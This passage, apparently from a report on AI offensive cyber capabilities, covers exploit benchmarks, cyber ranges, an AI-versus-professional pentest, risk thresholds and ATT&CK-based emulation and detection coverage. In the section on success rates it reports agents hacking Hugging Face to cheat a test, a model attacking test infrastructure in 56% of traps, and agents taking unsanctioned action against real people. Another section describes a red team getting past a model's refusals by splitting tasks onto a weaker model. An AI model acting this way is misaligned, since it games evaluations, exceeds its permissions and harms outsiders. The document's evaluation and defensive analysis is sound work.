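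By September, newer models had surpassed these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for that model, 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview's earlier result of 157 tasks is equivalent to 17.5%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic describes a later version of the benchmark, with 869 tasks and time limits of two or six hours. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

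Known solutions in the training data are a more serious problem. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that the models had learned from published material about old flaws, so it built a second set from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised. But if OpenAI scored both sets the same way, the old set badly understated the difference between the models. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old flaws and about seven times on the new ones.

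### Simulated networks

An exploit is one step of an intrusion, and a range tests whether an agent can carry out many steps in sequence. Two of AISI's ranges start the agent on a machine inside the network. "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company. "Cooling Tower" imitates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

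Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had since finished it in 2 of 10. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Chance could explain a rise from 3 to 6 in so few runs, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

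An agent can hardly find a new attack path in these ranges, because the designers arranged the weaknesses in a chain for it to follow. The OpenAI models' success on Zero Energy, which had no planted route, was stronger evidence that they can find new paths. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

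Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has its own ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan, adapt and recover from failed steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Ten professionals and a university network

A test on a real network can include things that the designers of a simulated one didn't think of. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professional penetration testers to look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and ran several AI agents on the same network. Each professional had a student's account and a machine with standard hacking tools, and could do up to ten hours of active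 work.

The researchers also entered their own framework, ARTEMIS, a different framework from ARTEX, which criminals use. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent assigns tasks to sub-agents, and another component checks each finding before submission. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted.

Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to discover and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. The best human scored 111.4, the better of two ARTEMIS versions scored 95.2, and the next human scored 90.0. The formula favours difficult exploits by design, but this had little effect on ARTEMIS's rank. The same version would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

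The framework mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and none when it ran in CyAgent, a simpler research framework. This difference barely showed on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, where GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person looking at a screen would have avoided. It reported successful logins because the server answered "200 OK", when it had only been sent back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over some Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it struggled with graphical pages. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that every human gave up on because their browsers refused to open a page with outdated encryption. It used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem.

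That last case is a small example of a new path made of old techniques. Six of the professionals had found the same weakness on a newer machine, and only the way of reaching it was different. ARTEMIS also ran the operation differently, starting a sub-agent whenever a scan turned up something interesting, with up to eight working at once. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

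The agents ran on models from 2025, so their ranking is out of date. Each ARTEMIS version also ran only once. An agent would probably rank first in a repeat with models from autumn 2026, but puzzle scores are not grounds for that prediction.

### Discoveries outside the scoreboard

In research settings, the clearest novelty is in the vulnerabilities AI finds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old, and gave selected technology companies access to the model so they could find and fix such flaws.

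Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges against current software and hardware that had no planted flaws. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, called Elite. The other difficulty labels were a poor guide to which challenges Sol could solve, since it solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard.

One of the zero-days Astra found was in a widely used database system. It lets an attacker who can reach the database over the network run commands with the database server's rights. The vulnerability is new, but ATT&CK already covers the attack. If the database faces the internet, the attack falls under Exploit Public-Facing Application, like the SQL injection at the web shop. If the attacker is already inside the network, it falls under Exploitation of Remote Services. As at the web shop, a rule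 that detects a server process starting a command shell would catch many attacks that use the vulnerability.

Unusual finds can also match known attack techniques. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way to let an app that has permission to read text messages also change or delete them. ATT&CK's mobile catalogue already lists this technique as SMS Control.

It is less clear whether models have invented new techniques, partly because exploit writers use "technique" much more narrowly than MITRE does. In Anthropic's account of ExploitBench, a reviewer remarks that Mythos worked "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". This is evidence of original work on how to corrupt memory in V8, but in ATT&CK it would still be a detail of a procedure under an existing entry.

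Anthropic's risk policy similarly distinguishes a lower tier, for models that help with known attack techniques, from an upper tier, for models that run operations alone, with novel offensive capability and adaptive persistence. Anthropic writes in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1, that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", even though the model turned Firefox flaws into full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts.

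On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms, and they are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

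Discovering a weakness in an algorithm is more important than discovering most zero-days, because the weakness affects every program that uses the algorithm, including those whose programmers made no mistake, and the remedy may be to replace it everywhere. A bug in one database affects the people who run that database, and its makers can fix the code.

Even so, an attacker might exploit it with a catalogued technique. If a weakness let someone read encrypted traffic, the attacker would record the traffic as it passed, a technique listed in ATT&CK as Network Sniffing, and decrypt it later on their own machines. That entry would be of little help to the defender, because passive recording leaves almost no telemetry and the decryption leaves none. Existing rules had a chance of detecting the familiar technique in the database case, but they would not here.

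### What a success rate leaves out

In most of these tests, nobody was trying to stop the agents. AISI notes that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. In the university test, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. AISI has been adding active defences to its ranges.

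An agent that makes a great deal of noise therefore scores the same as a quiet one. Suppose a defender has only a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. An agent that otherwise never fails would finish with probability

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

so a perfect score on an undefended range would become roughly one success in five.

Irregular measured stealth separately. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. The evasion tasks are part of a set of only 22, so small differences aren't meaningful, but a large improvement would probably have shown. Skill at breaking in and skill at staying hidden don't seem to improve together automatically.

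A limit on tokens or time can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. On its cyber ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that results would probably still have improved with more. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none in the next five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still finding exploits well after the two-hour limit, so a short test would have understated the gap between the two models.

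An agent can also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Siddik cites reports that they were looking for secret information to cheat the test. OpenAI later set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Also in July 2026, agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. Anyone reading a score therefore needs to check that the tester examined how the agent succeeded.

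### What an attack costs and whom it helps

Lin and colleagues estimate that the cheaper version of the AI agent ARTEMIS costs about $18 an hour and the better one $59, compared with $60 for a professional. Over ten hours, the cheaper version produced six valid findings for about $182, or $30 each. The ten professionals together reported 69, which at $60 an hour comes to $87 each. But five of the cheaper version's eleven reports were wrong. If a person paid $60 an hour spends an hour checking each false report, the cost per valid finding rises to about $80, which removes most of the saving. An attacker has less need for this checking, because a false finding usually fails when the agent tries to use it.

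Published costs for exploits can mislead in a different way. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym cost $22.99 on average. An attacker can't know beforehand which flaws will work, however, and has to pay for the failures too. The average attempt cost $34.55, so each of the 120 exploits really cost

$$\frac{898 \times 34.55}{120} \approx 259$$

dollars. By the same calculation an exploit cost about $423 with GPT-5.4 and $1,300 with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the most expensive of the three per attempt and the cheapest per exploit.

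At these prices, an agent doesn't have to be reliable to be profitable for attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers who can try thousands of targets will profit even if most attempts fail.

Cost comparisons show whether an agent could replace an expert, while uplift is how much more a particular person can do with the model than without it. To measure uplift directly, researchers would give the same task to two similar groups, only one of which has the model, and compare the results. Testing the model alone gives part of the answer for beginners, because if an agent can finish a cyber range without help, a beginner who can start the agent has gained nearly all of that ability. An expert who could have done the work anyway may mostly save time, which the test doesn't measure.

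### From scores to risk thresholds

AI companies must decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' rules and finds that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about harm. Several rules refer to uplift, meaning how much a model adds to an attacker's capability. Amazon's rule concerns uplift to moderately skilled attackers, while Microsoft's concerns uplift to low-skilled or medium-skilled ones. Magic, a company that builds coding models, is unusual in giving numbers, such as a tenfold drop in what an expert pays to discover a zero-day vulnerability.

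OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how much judgement is involved in rating a model's capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it had. A model reaches this level if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against such targets when given a general goal.

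OpenAI's published evidence fits the first condition better than the second. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. Starting with an ordinary user's rights, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system. These are only two systems, though, and the rule requires "many". Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have given Astra different amounts of help and time, or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's conclusion seems a reasonable precaution, though a benchmark score alone would not have settled the question.

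The rules also differ in what they count as new. OpenAI's first condition requires only new vulnerabilities, so Astra could meet it by finding new flaws and exploiting them in well-known ways. Anthropic's upper tier also requires a model that can run a whole operation on its own. So if one company rates its model "Critical" and another places its model in its lower tier, the two models aren't necessarily far apart in capability.

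Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, as a way to connect test results to harm. A simplified example shows what that could add. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, its safeguards stop 90% of them, its exploits work 20% of the time, and the victims' other defences stop 80% of the attacks that get that far. The result is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$$

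successful attacks. If the exploits work twice as often, there are 8. If someone instead releases an equally capable model without safeguards, there are 40. The benchmark would register the first change and miss the second, which is much larger.

These numbers are invented, and a full network would also let them depend on one another. For instance, skilled attackers are probably better at both getting past safeguards and avoiding detection. Good estimates are hard to find. Tests can supply the 20%, but the number of people who will try and the share that defenders will stop have to come from other sources.

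### Why real attacks can stay ordinary

The high scores are consistent with what CISA and the NCSC saw in the field. Tests reward agents for the hardest things they can do, and Lin and colleagues deliberately gave extra points for technical difficulty. Criminals gain nothing from difficulty itself, so if a stolen password works at one company in a hundred, it makes sense to try it everywhere before paying for a new exploit.

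Most attackers can't use the models as the testers did. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on ExploitGym, and the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had used a single tool. Anthropic reports that one outside team spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits from Claude Fable 5.1 for flaws that were already public. The team never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded by splitting up the work and having a weaker model do the critical parts. For a known flaw, an attacker would usually do better to use the weaker model from the start.

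That protection lasts only while the strongest models stay behind their filters. In 2025, open models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, open models would roughly match GPT-6 Astra's abilities between about March and July 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't show whether open models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so reaching that level may take longer.

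## What ATT&CK-based emulation can and cannot test

Adversary emulation tests a network's defences. Defenders replay the documented behaviour of a known attacker against their own systems and record what their security tools detect. Most cyber ranges instead measure what an attacker can do to a network that nobody is defending.

Some people call emulation "simulation", but *Autonomous Emulation of Adversary Procedures in the (Pre-)Compromise Domain* (Bakker, 2022) distinguishes the two. It uses "emulation" for copying one group's methods as closely as possible and "simulation" for borrowing more freely from real attacks. Practical constraints often make close copying impossible, so many exercises fall between the two.

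### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the owners of the web shop learn that a criminal group, also invented, has robbed several similar shops using the same six steps as in the earlier example. They want to know whether they would notice the same attack on their own shop.

They have to choose the attacker carefully, since they would learn little from imitating a group that never attacks shops. Large organisations pay specialists to choose. Bakker explains that under TIBER-EU, a European framework for testing financial institutions, a threat intelligence company first works out which attackers pose a realistic threat and what they could learn about the organisation from outside. Hired attackers, known as the red team, then write detailed scenarios and carry them out. Afterwards, they and the defenders, known as the blue team, compare what the red team did with what the blue team found.

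The shop's owners have only public reports, which might say that the group stole passwords from memory and used Remote Desktop to move to other machines. The testers have to turn that into commands, each for a specific account, machine and folder. They can type the commands by hand or use a tool.

Atomic Red Team is a public library of small, ready-made attack actions matched to ATT&CK techniques. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) reports that it covers 14 of the 15 tactics but has no planner, so the tester decides what to run and when. Caldera, an open-source platform that MITRE published in 2019, can run a whole sequence of actions. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) defines Caldera's terms. An "ability" is one technique written as commands for a particular operating system, and an "adversary"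 is a set of abilities in a logical order. An "agent" is a small program, not an AI agent, that runs the abilities on the target machine and returns their output.

The results for the shop might look like this.

| Step | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the search box | Send database code that opens a command shell | Detected |
| Look up the network settings | Run `ipconfig` | Logged |
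| Steal the administrator's password | Run a PowerShell script against lsass.exe | Blocked |
| Log on to the file server | Use Remote Desktop with that password | Logged |
| Pack the records | Put dummy data in a password-protected archive | Nothing recorded |
| Send the archive out | Upload it to a new cloud account | Detected |

"Detected" means an alert appeared, and "logged" means a record exists but nobody got an alert. After the block in the third step, the testers give themselves the password and continue so that they can test the last three steps.

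Coverage is the share of tested techniques that the defence detects or blocks, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. If the owners also count the logged steps, coverage rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%. Dividing the original 3 by all 227 techniques in the current catalogue gives about 1%. Anyone quoting a coverage figure therefore needs to give the denominator and say whether a log entry counts. A higher figure is not always better, since the shop could raise its coverage by sending an alert every time someone runs `ipconfig`.

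The testers also need to check that each command ran. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* points out that the same command can succeed or fail depending on the version of Windows or the layout of the network. If the PowerShell script fails because of a mistyped path, the result can look just like a successful defence.

### What a replay is good for

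An emulation exercise finds mundane faults that nobody would otherwise notice until a real break-in, such as a sensor missing from one server or alerts going to someone who has left the company. The analyst who searched proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs never contained, would have discovered the problem in the first test. Most AI-assisted intrusions that investigators have described so far used familiar methods, so these checks remain useful against them.

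The replay also works as a regression test, which repeats an old test to check that a change has broken nothing. If the shop updates its security software and the password theft is no longer blocked, the update is the likely cause, because the attack is the same as last month. Ferraz and de Souza ran two emulated campaigns in Caldera ten times each, restored the machines to a clean state after every run, and got consistent results.

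That consistency is a drawback in training, because defenders who have seen the scenario before know what comes next. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore want tools that can vary the attack path between runs but can also repeat a run exactly by fixing the random choices in advance.

ATT&CK's technique names let the red team, which plays the attacker, and the blue team, which defends, compare their records. If the red team logs that it performed Local Data Staging at 14:05, the blue team can look for a matching record. When a government publishes an advisory about a new group, the organization can also compare the listed techniques with those it has already tested.

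### How "100% detection" comes about

MITRE has run exercises of this kind since 2018 on commercial security products that companies volunteer. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the preparation. One team picks an attacker and reconstructs its methods from threat reports and malware samples, another builds the tools and breaks into a mock company network, and a third works out what a product ought to detect and from which data. The products let every step run in the detection tests but may intervene in the protection tests, where MITRE records where the attack stopped.

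Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the four rounds of the evaluation from 2018 to 2022. In the last round, products received one of five grades for each small step of the attack. "None" means the product had no data on the step. "Telemetry" means it recorded the event but did not flag it as malicious. The three higher grades are for alarms and depend on whether the alarm gave no explanation, the attacker's purpose, or both the purpose and the method.

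This lets companies choose a flattering number. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection coverage across the 20 steps of the 2020 round, which copied the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. Those steps consisted of 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 substeps and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it recorded, so it raised an alarm for 64 of the 174, or 37%.

A product can easily score 100% on steps if detecting one substep counts as detecting the whole step. With 174 substeps in 20 steps, the average step has about nine. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of detecting each substep, independently of the others. It has a 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96% chance of detecting at least one substep in a step of nine, and a 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% chance of doing so in all 20 steps. It could then advertise 100% detection despite missing about 70% of the substeps.

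Reporting results by substep doesn't remove the problem. Sophos advertises that it detected all 16 steps and 90 substeps of the 2025 round, and says in a footnote that this result came from the "Configuration Change" run. In the rounds Shen and colleagues studied, MITRE used that term for alerts that appeared only after someone had modified the product's settings. In a real attack, the victim can't change the settings and have the attack repeated.

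Detection results also call for caution because a product can do well by raising too many alarms. In the same round, according to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* by the research company Forrester, Sophos's product generated hundreds of alerts, many of them of medium or low severity, while CrowdStrike's, Cybereason's and ESET's generated only a handful for each scenario. The Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet products also blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms. Some of what MITRE tests is harmless in most circumstances. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of opening a Unix shell, which both attackers and administrators do. A product could get full marks on that step by raising an alarm every time, but customers would switch it off.

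The false-alarm test is an improvement, since Shen and colleagues had no such data for the earlier rounds. But MITRE dropped another 2025 test, in which the attacker tampered with the trust settings of a logon system, because the tampering was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. That was probably fair for a product test, though it means the results leave out the kind of behaviour a careful attacker would choose.

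MITRE does not rank the products. Customers who try will find large gaps, because only 11 companies took part in 2025, down from 19 the year before, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not participate. The security company Field Effect announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round, and its announcement includes MITRE's standard warning that results from a controlled test may not hold in every real network (Field Effect, 2026).

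### One procedure stands for a whole technique

The testers try one way of archiving dummy data, but the chart shows a result for the technique as a whole. Shen and colleagues found that every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data in the 2020 round, but only one product in 30 did in the 2022 round. A company that had seen only the 2020 results would have considered the technique solved. The products had improved in general between the two rounds, so a sudden loss of ability does not plausibly explain the drop. Shen and colleagues conclude that the same technique can involve completely different procedures, and that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring detection.

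Emulation probably makes this worse because of the procedures testers choose. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) notes that security companies usually write detection rules from specific observations of an attack. Such rules cover less when attackers do the same thing another way. Testers also take their procedures from public reports, often the same ones the rules are based on. The exercise therefore tends to test the version of a technique that the defence is most likely to catch.

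Coverage is even less reliable if a company calculates it from the labels on its rules without running any attacks. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products from October 2022. The products had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Two of the three give each rule a risk score, and counting only their high-risk rules cut the coverage to 25% and 26%. Analysts are less likely to look at alerts from the other rules.

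The labels also depend on who applies them. Elastic and Splunk, two of the products, have nearly identical rules for nslookup.exe, a Windows tool that looks up internet addresses, so almost any event that triggers one would trigger the other. Elastic labels the activity as a way of controlling a compromised machine, and Splunk labels it as a way of stealing data. A company that switched from one product to the other would see one box on its chart turn red and another turn green, with almost no change in what it could detect. Another Splunk rule, which looks for PowerShell started by any of five system programs, is labeled with six techniques, so it can fill six boxes by itself. Carbon Black, the third product, had 142 rules for a single technique, which together fill one box.

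Public rule collections have similar gaps. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) counted 3,110 rules in the main set of Sigma, a widely used public collection, and found that 348 of them had a tactic label but no technique label. Another 1,058 had only a broad technique label, although narrower sub-techniques exist. A count of technique labels would miss the first group and would not show which sub-techniques the second group covers.

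Virkud and colleagues also looked at why none of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. The most common reason was that the known detection methods work badly, often because they cause too many false alarms. Other techniques happen outside what the products monitor, for example when an attacker reads the victim's social media pages. Full coverage would therefore require rules that a company would have good reason not to use. Yet a firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

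These two studies show that coverage is a poor guide to which behaviour a product will detect. Neither compares coverage with the intrusions customers suffered, so they don't show how many a company would prevent by raising its coverage from 50% to 70%. Buyers would most like to have that number, but estimating it would take incident records from many companies.

### Plans built from incomplete records

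An emulation plan can only include what someone has reported from past attacks. It cannot include an exploit that an AI tool has just written, but it can include the steps that usually follow an exploit.

ATT&CK's machine-readable data leave out the order of an attacker's steps and the conditions each step needs. Ferraz and de Souza concluded in December 2025 that the data are therefore not enough on their own to reconstruct a multi-stage attack. The recorded campaigns also have little in common. Even the most common technique, copying tools onto the victim's machine, appeared in only 28 of the 51 campaigns.

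ATT&CK's group pages together cover 488 of the 835 techniques and sub-techniques in the data, while its campaign pages cover 297, so Ferraz and de Souza recommend starting from the groups. But a group's page combines everything reported about the group over the years, so a plan that works through every technique on the page may well contain steps that the group never used together in one intrusion.

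To find out what was missing in practice, the researchers used Caldera to rebuild two campaigns, ShadowRay and Soft Cell, the latter a multi-year intrusion into telecommunications networks. The data didn't show the order in which the techniques were used, so the researchers arranged them by tactic, from reconnaissance to damage. They then looked for commands, often starting from Atomic Red Team, and adapted them. Generic commands were enough for looking around a system, but breaking in, gaining higher privileges and removing data needed file paths, machine names, passwords and other details that an analyst had to supply.

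With those details added, every run worked, taking about one minute for ShadowRay and two for Soft Cell. The researchers had set up the target machines so that the steps would succeed. The runs are good evidence that analysts can turn ATT&CK data into a repeatable exercise, but they don't show that the exercise resembles what happened to the victims, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

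The invented order matters for rules that link several steps, such as a password theft and a later logon. Such a rule may fail if the real attacker did something else between those steps, and a test that follows the order of ATT&CK's tactics would not reveal the failure.

### An attack that carries on regardless

In a simple emulation, the attacker's moves are planned in advance and the defence can't change them. In MITRE's detection tests, the attack continues whatever the product reports. In the protection tests, a block can end the scenario with credit to the defender, so the test doesn't cover what an adaptive attacker would try next. The shop's table has the same gap. It shows that the defence blocked one way of stealing the password, but the testers then gave themselves the password instead of looking for another way to get it.

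The plan also doesn't record who chooses the steps, because ATT&CK has no technique ID for an AI that directs an attack. If testers used a fixed script to replay all 30 techniques of GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude, they would test whether the defence can detect each technique, but they would leave out the AI's decisions, which Anthropic considers the dangerous part.

Emulation tools can run attacks quickly, but the coverage figure does not measure whether anyone responded in time. The two rebuilt campaigns took less time than many people need to read an alert. In the rounds that Shen and colleagues analysed, MITRE marked some alerts as "delayed" but did not publish how long the delay was. For the 2024 round, Field Effect reports detecting something in every step, with a mean time to detection of 11 minutes. That may be excellent for an intrusion that lasts a week, but it would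 be too late for some victims of the PaperCut campaign, where the attackers got from one foothold to control of an entire Windows network within minutes.

An ordinary exercise also covers a single organisation. It can't test what happens when an attacker tries the same attack on a hundred organisations and needs only one to miss it, or when forty customers of the same security company need help on the same evening.

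### Six steps at fifty percent

A small calculation shows how much can depend on the attacker's choice of procedure. Suppose an intrusion has six steps and the defence detects each of them half the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one detection is

$$1 - 0.5^6 \approx 98.4\%$$

which sounds reassuring. But suppose the 50% at each step is an average over four procedures, which the defence detects 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time. The last figure might mean that only one machine in ten has the setting needed to see that procedure.

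An attacker who picks a procedure at random at each step still faces a 50% chance of detection, so the total stays at 98.4%. With four procedures at six steps there are 4,096 different attacks, and yet this variety doesn't help the attacker at all on average. An attacker who always picks the least-detected procedure cuts the chance of at least one detection to

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 46.9\%$$

A plan built from well-known reports may do the opposite and use the best-detected procedure every time. The same defence then seems almost perfect.

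| Choice of procedure | Detection at each step | At least one detection | Intrusions with no detection, per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-detected every time | 90% | 99.9999% | 0.0001 |
| Random | 50% | 98.4% | 1.6 |
| Least-detected every time | 10% | 46.9% | 53 |

The defence is the same in all three rows. If an exercise includes only one procedure per step, the owners can't learn from it which row applies to their next attacker.

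The number of targets matters even if the attacker chooses at random. If 100 organisations each have a 98.4% chance of detecting something, the chance that at least one of them sees nothing is

$$1 - 0.984^{100} \approx 79\%$$

when calculated with the unrounded figure. Each organisation can be fairly confident about its own network, and the attacker can be fairly confident of getting through somewhere. An extortionist who doesn't mind which company pays needs only that. For a spy who wants one particular company's files, the other 99 targets are no help.

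### How well the example holds up

The attacker doesn't know in advance which procedure is detected only 10% of the time, and finding out risks detection. This is a strong objection if the attacker has to learn inside the target's network. An attacker who tries all four procedures once at a single step has a 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 2% chance of going unnoticed. Today's public frameworks are noisy, so a company that watches its alerts closely has a good chance of noticing their trial and error.

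But the attacker could learn elsewhere, either by practising against the same security product on a private machine or by using some of the victims to find out what works. If 20 of the 100 organisations are enough to find the weak procedures, and the rest have the same weaknesses, the attacker gets through about 42 of the remaining 80 undetected. Choosing procedures at random would have succeeded undetected at fewer than two of the 100. To learn from victims, though, the attacker needs to find out which attempts the defenders noticed. The attacker can usually tell when an attempt has been blocked, but not when it has only raised a silent alert. Defenders who monitor without blocking therefore reveal less, but they let the step succeed.

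The steps are also not independent. This sometimes makes the defence better than the example suggests, because a product may react to several odd events together when it would have ignored each one alone. Shen and colleagues found signs of this in the protection tests of the 2022 round. In the two longer scenarios they examined in detail, 21 of 22 products blocked the attack. MITRE had split another chain of steps into separate short tests, and in three of these only 16, 12 and 15 products blocked the attack. The test with the lowest result had just two steps. These short tests also contained stealthier behaviour, so the missing context explains an unknown part of the difference.

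Dependence can also make the defence worse. Suppose that half of the organisations run their security tools well and detect each step 80% of the time, and the other half run them badly and detect each step 20% of the time. The average is still 50%. The chance of at least one detection at a randomly chosen organisation is now

$$1 - \frac{0.2^6 + 0.8^6}{2} \approx 86.9\%$$

so about 13 of 100 intrusions go undetected instead of 1.6, and nearly all of those are at the badly run organisations. This seems closer to real life than independence, since a missing sensor or an overworked team affects every step at once. An emulation exercise can at least tell an organisation which half it is in.

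Another objection is that emulation tools no longer have to follow a script. MITRE Caldera's *How to Build Planners* gives the example of a planner that first tries to gain administrator rights. If that works, the planner makes sure it can return to the machine later. If it fails, the planner collects data at once, in case it loses access. It moves to other machines only if it has found what it needs to reach them. With Caldera's Look Ahead Planner, the user assigns rewards to certain actions, such as stealing sensitive files, and the planner calculates which earlier steps will lead to the largest total reward.

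Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found that most automated tools still repeat the same sequence of actions every time they run against the same system. Their Caldera plugin, Bounty Hunter, selects actions partly at random, so its path varies. The user can also weight the selection toward actions that are easier or harder to detect. In a simulated company network, the plugin gained initial access and then took over the whole Windows domain without being given information about the target in advance.

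Defenders who use ATT&CK can already avoid a fixed order of actions, which is a limit only of simple exercises. Planners also meet a minimal definition of adaptation: if security software blocks the attempt to gain administrator rights, the example planner takes its other branch. But it handles a block like any other failure, without identifying which product intervened or what the product reacted to, and it can choose only among the actions in its library. Bounty Hunter can favor quiet actions because detectability is one of the properties it uses to choose them. If an action's detectability value is wrong for a particular network, choosing that supposedly quiet action won't make the attack quieter there.

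## Testing defences with AI attackers that adapt

A defender can also give an AI agent a goal instead of a list of steps, and let it find its own way through a copy of the network while another agent, or a person, tries to stop it. At the web shop, the goal might be to get the customer records off the file server. If the security software stops the agent from stealing the administrator's password, the agent has to look for another way to reach the records, and the owners find out whether there is one.

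In *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, a paper for SANS, Yin (2026) complains that traditional emulation leaves defenders relying on "static tests that quickly become obsolete". This criticism applies better to plans that copy one attacker's route than to simple checks for faults such as a missing sensor.

### Ranges with an active defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the same ranges with and without an AI defender. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. It started with an entry point but no map of the network or passwords for the machines inside. With no defender, it took full control of 11 machines in about four hours on an enterprise range of about 20. It used only default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software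 flaws.

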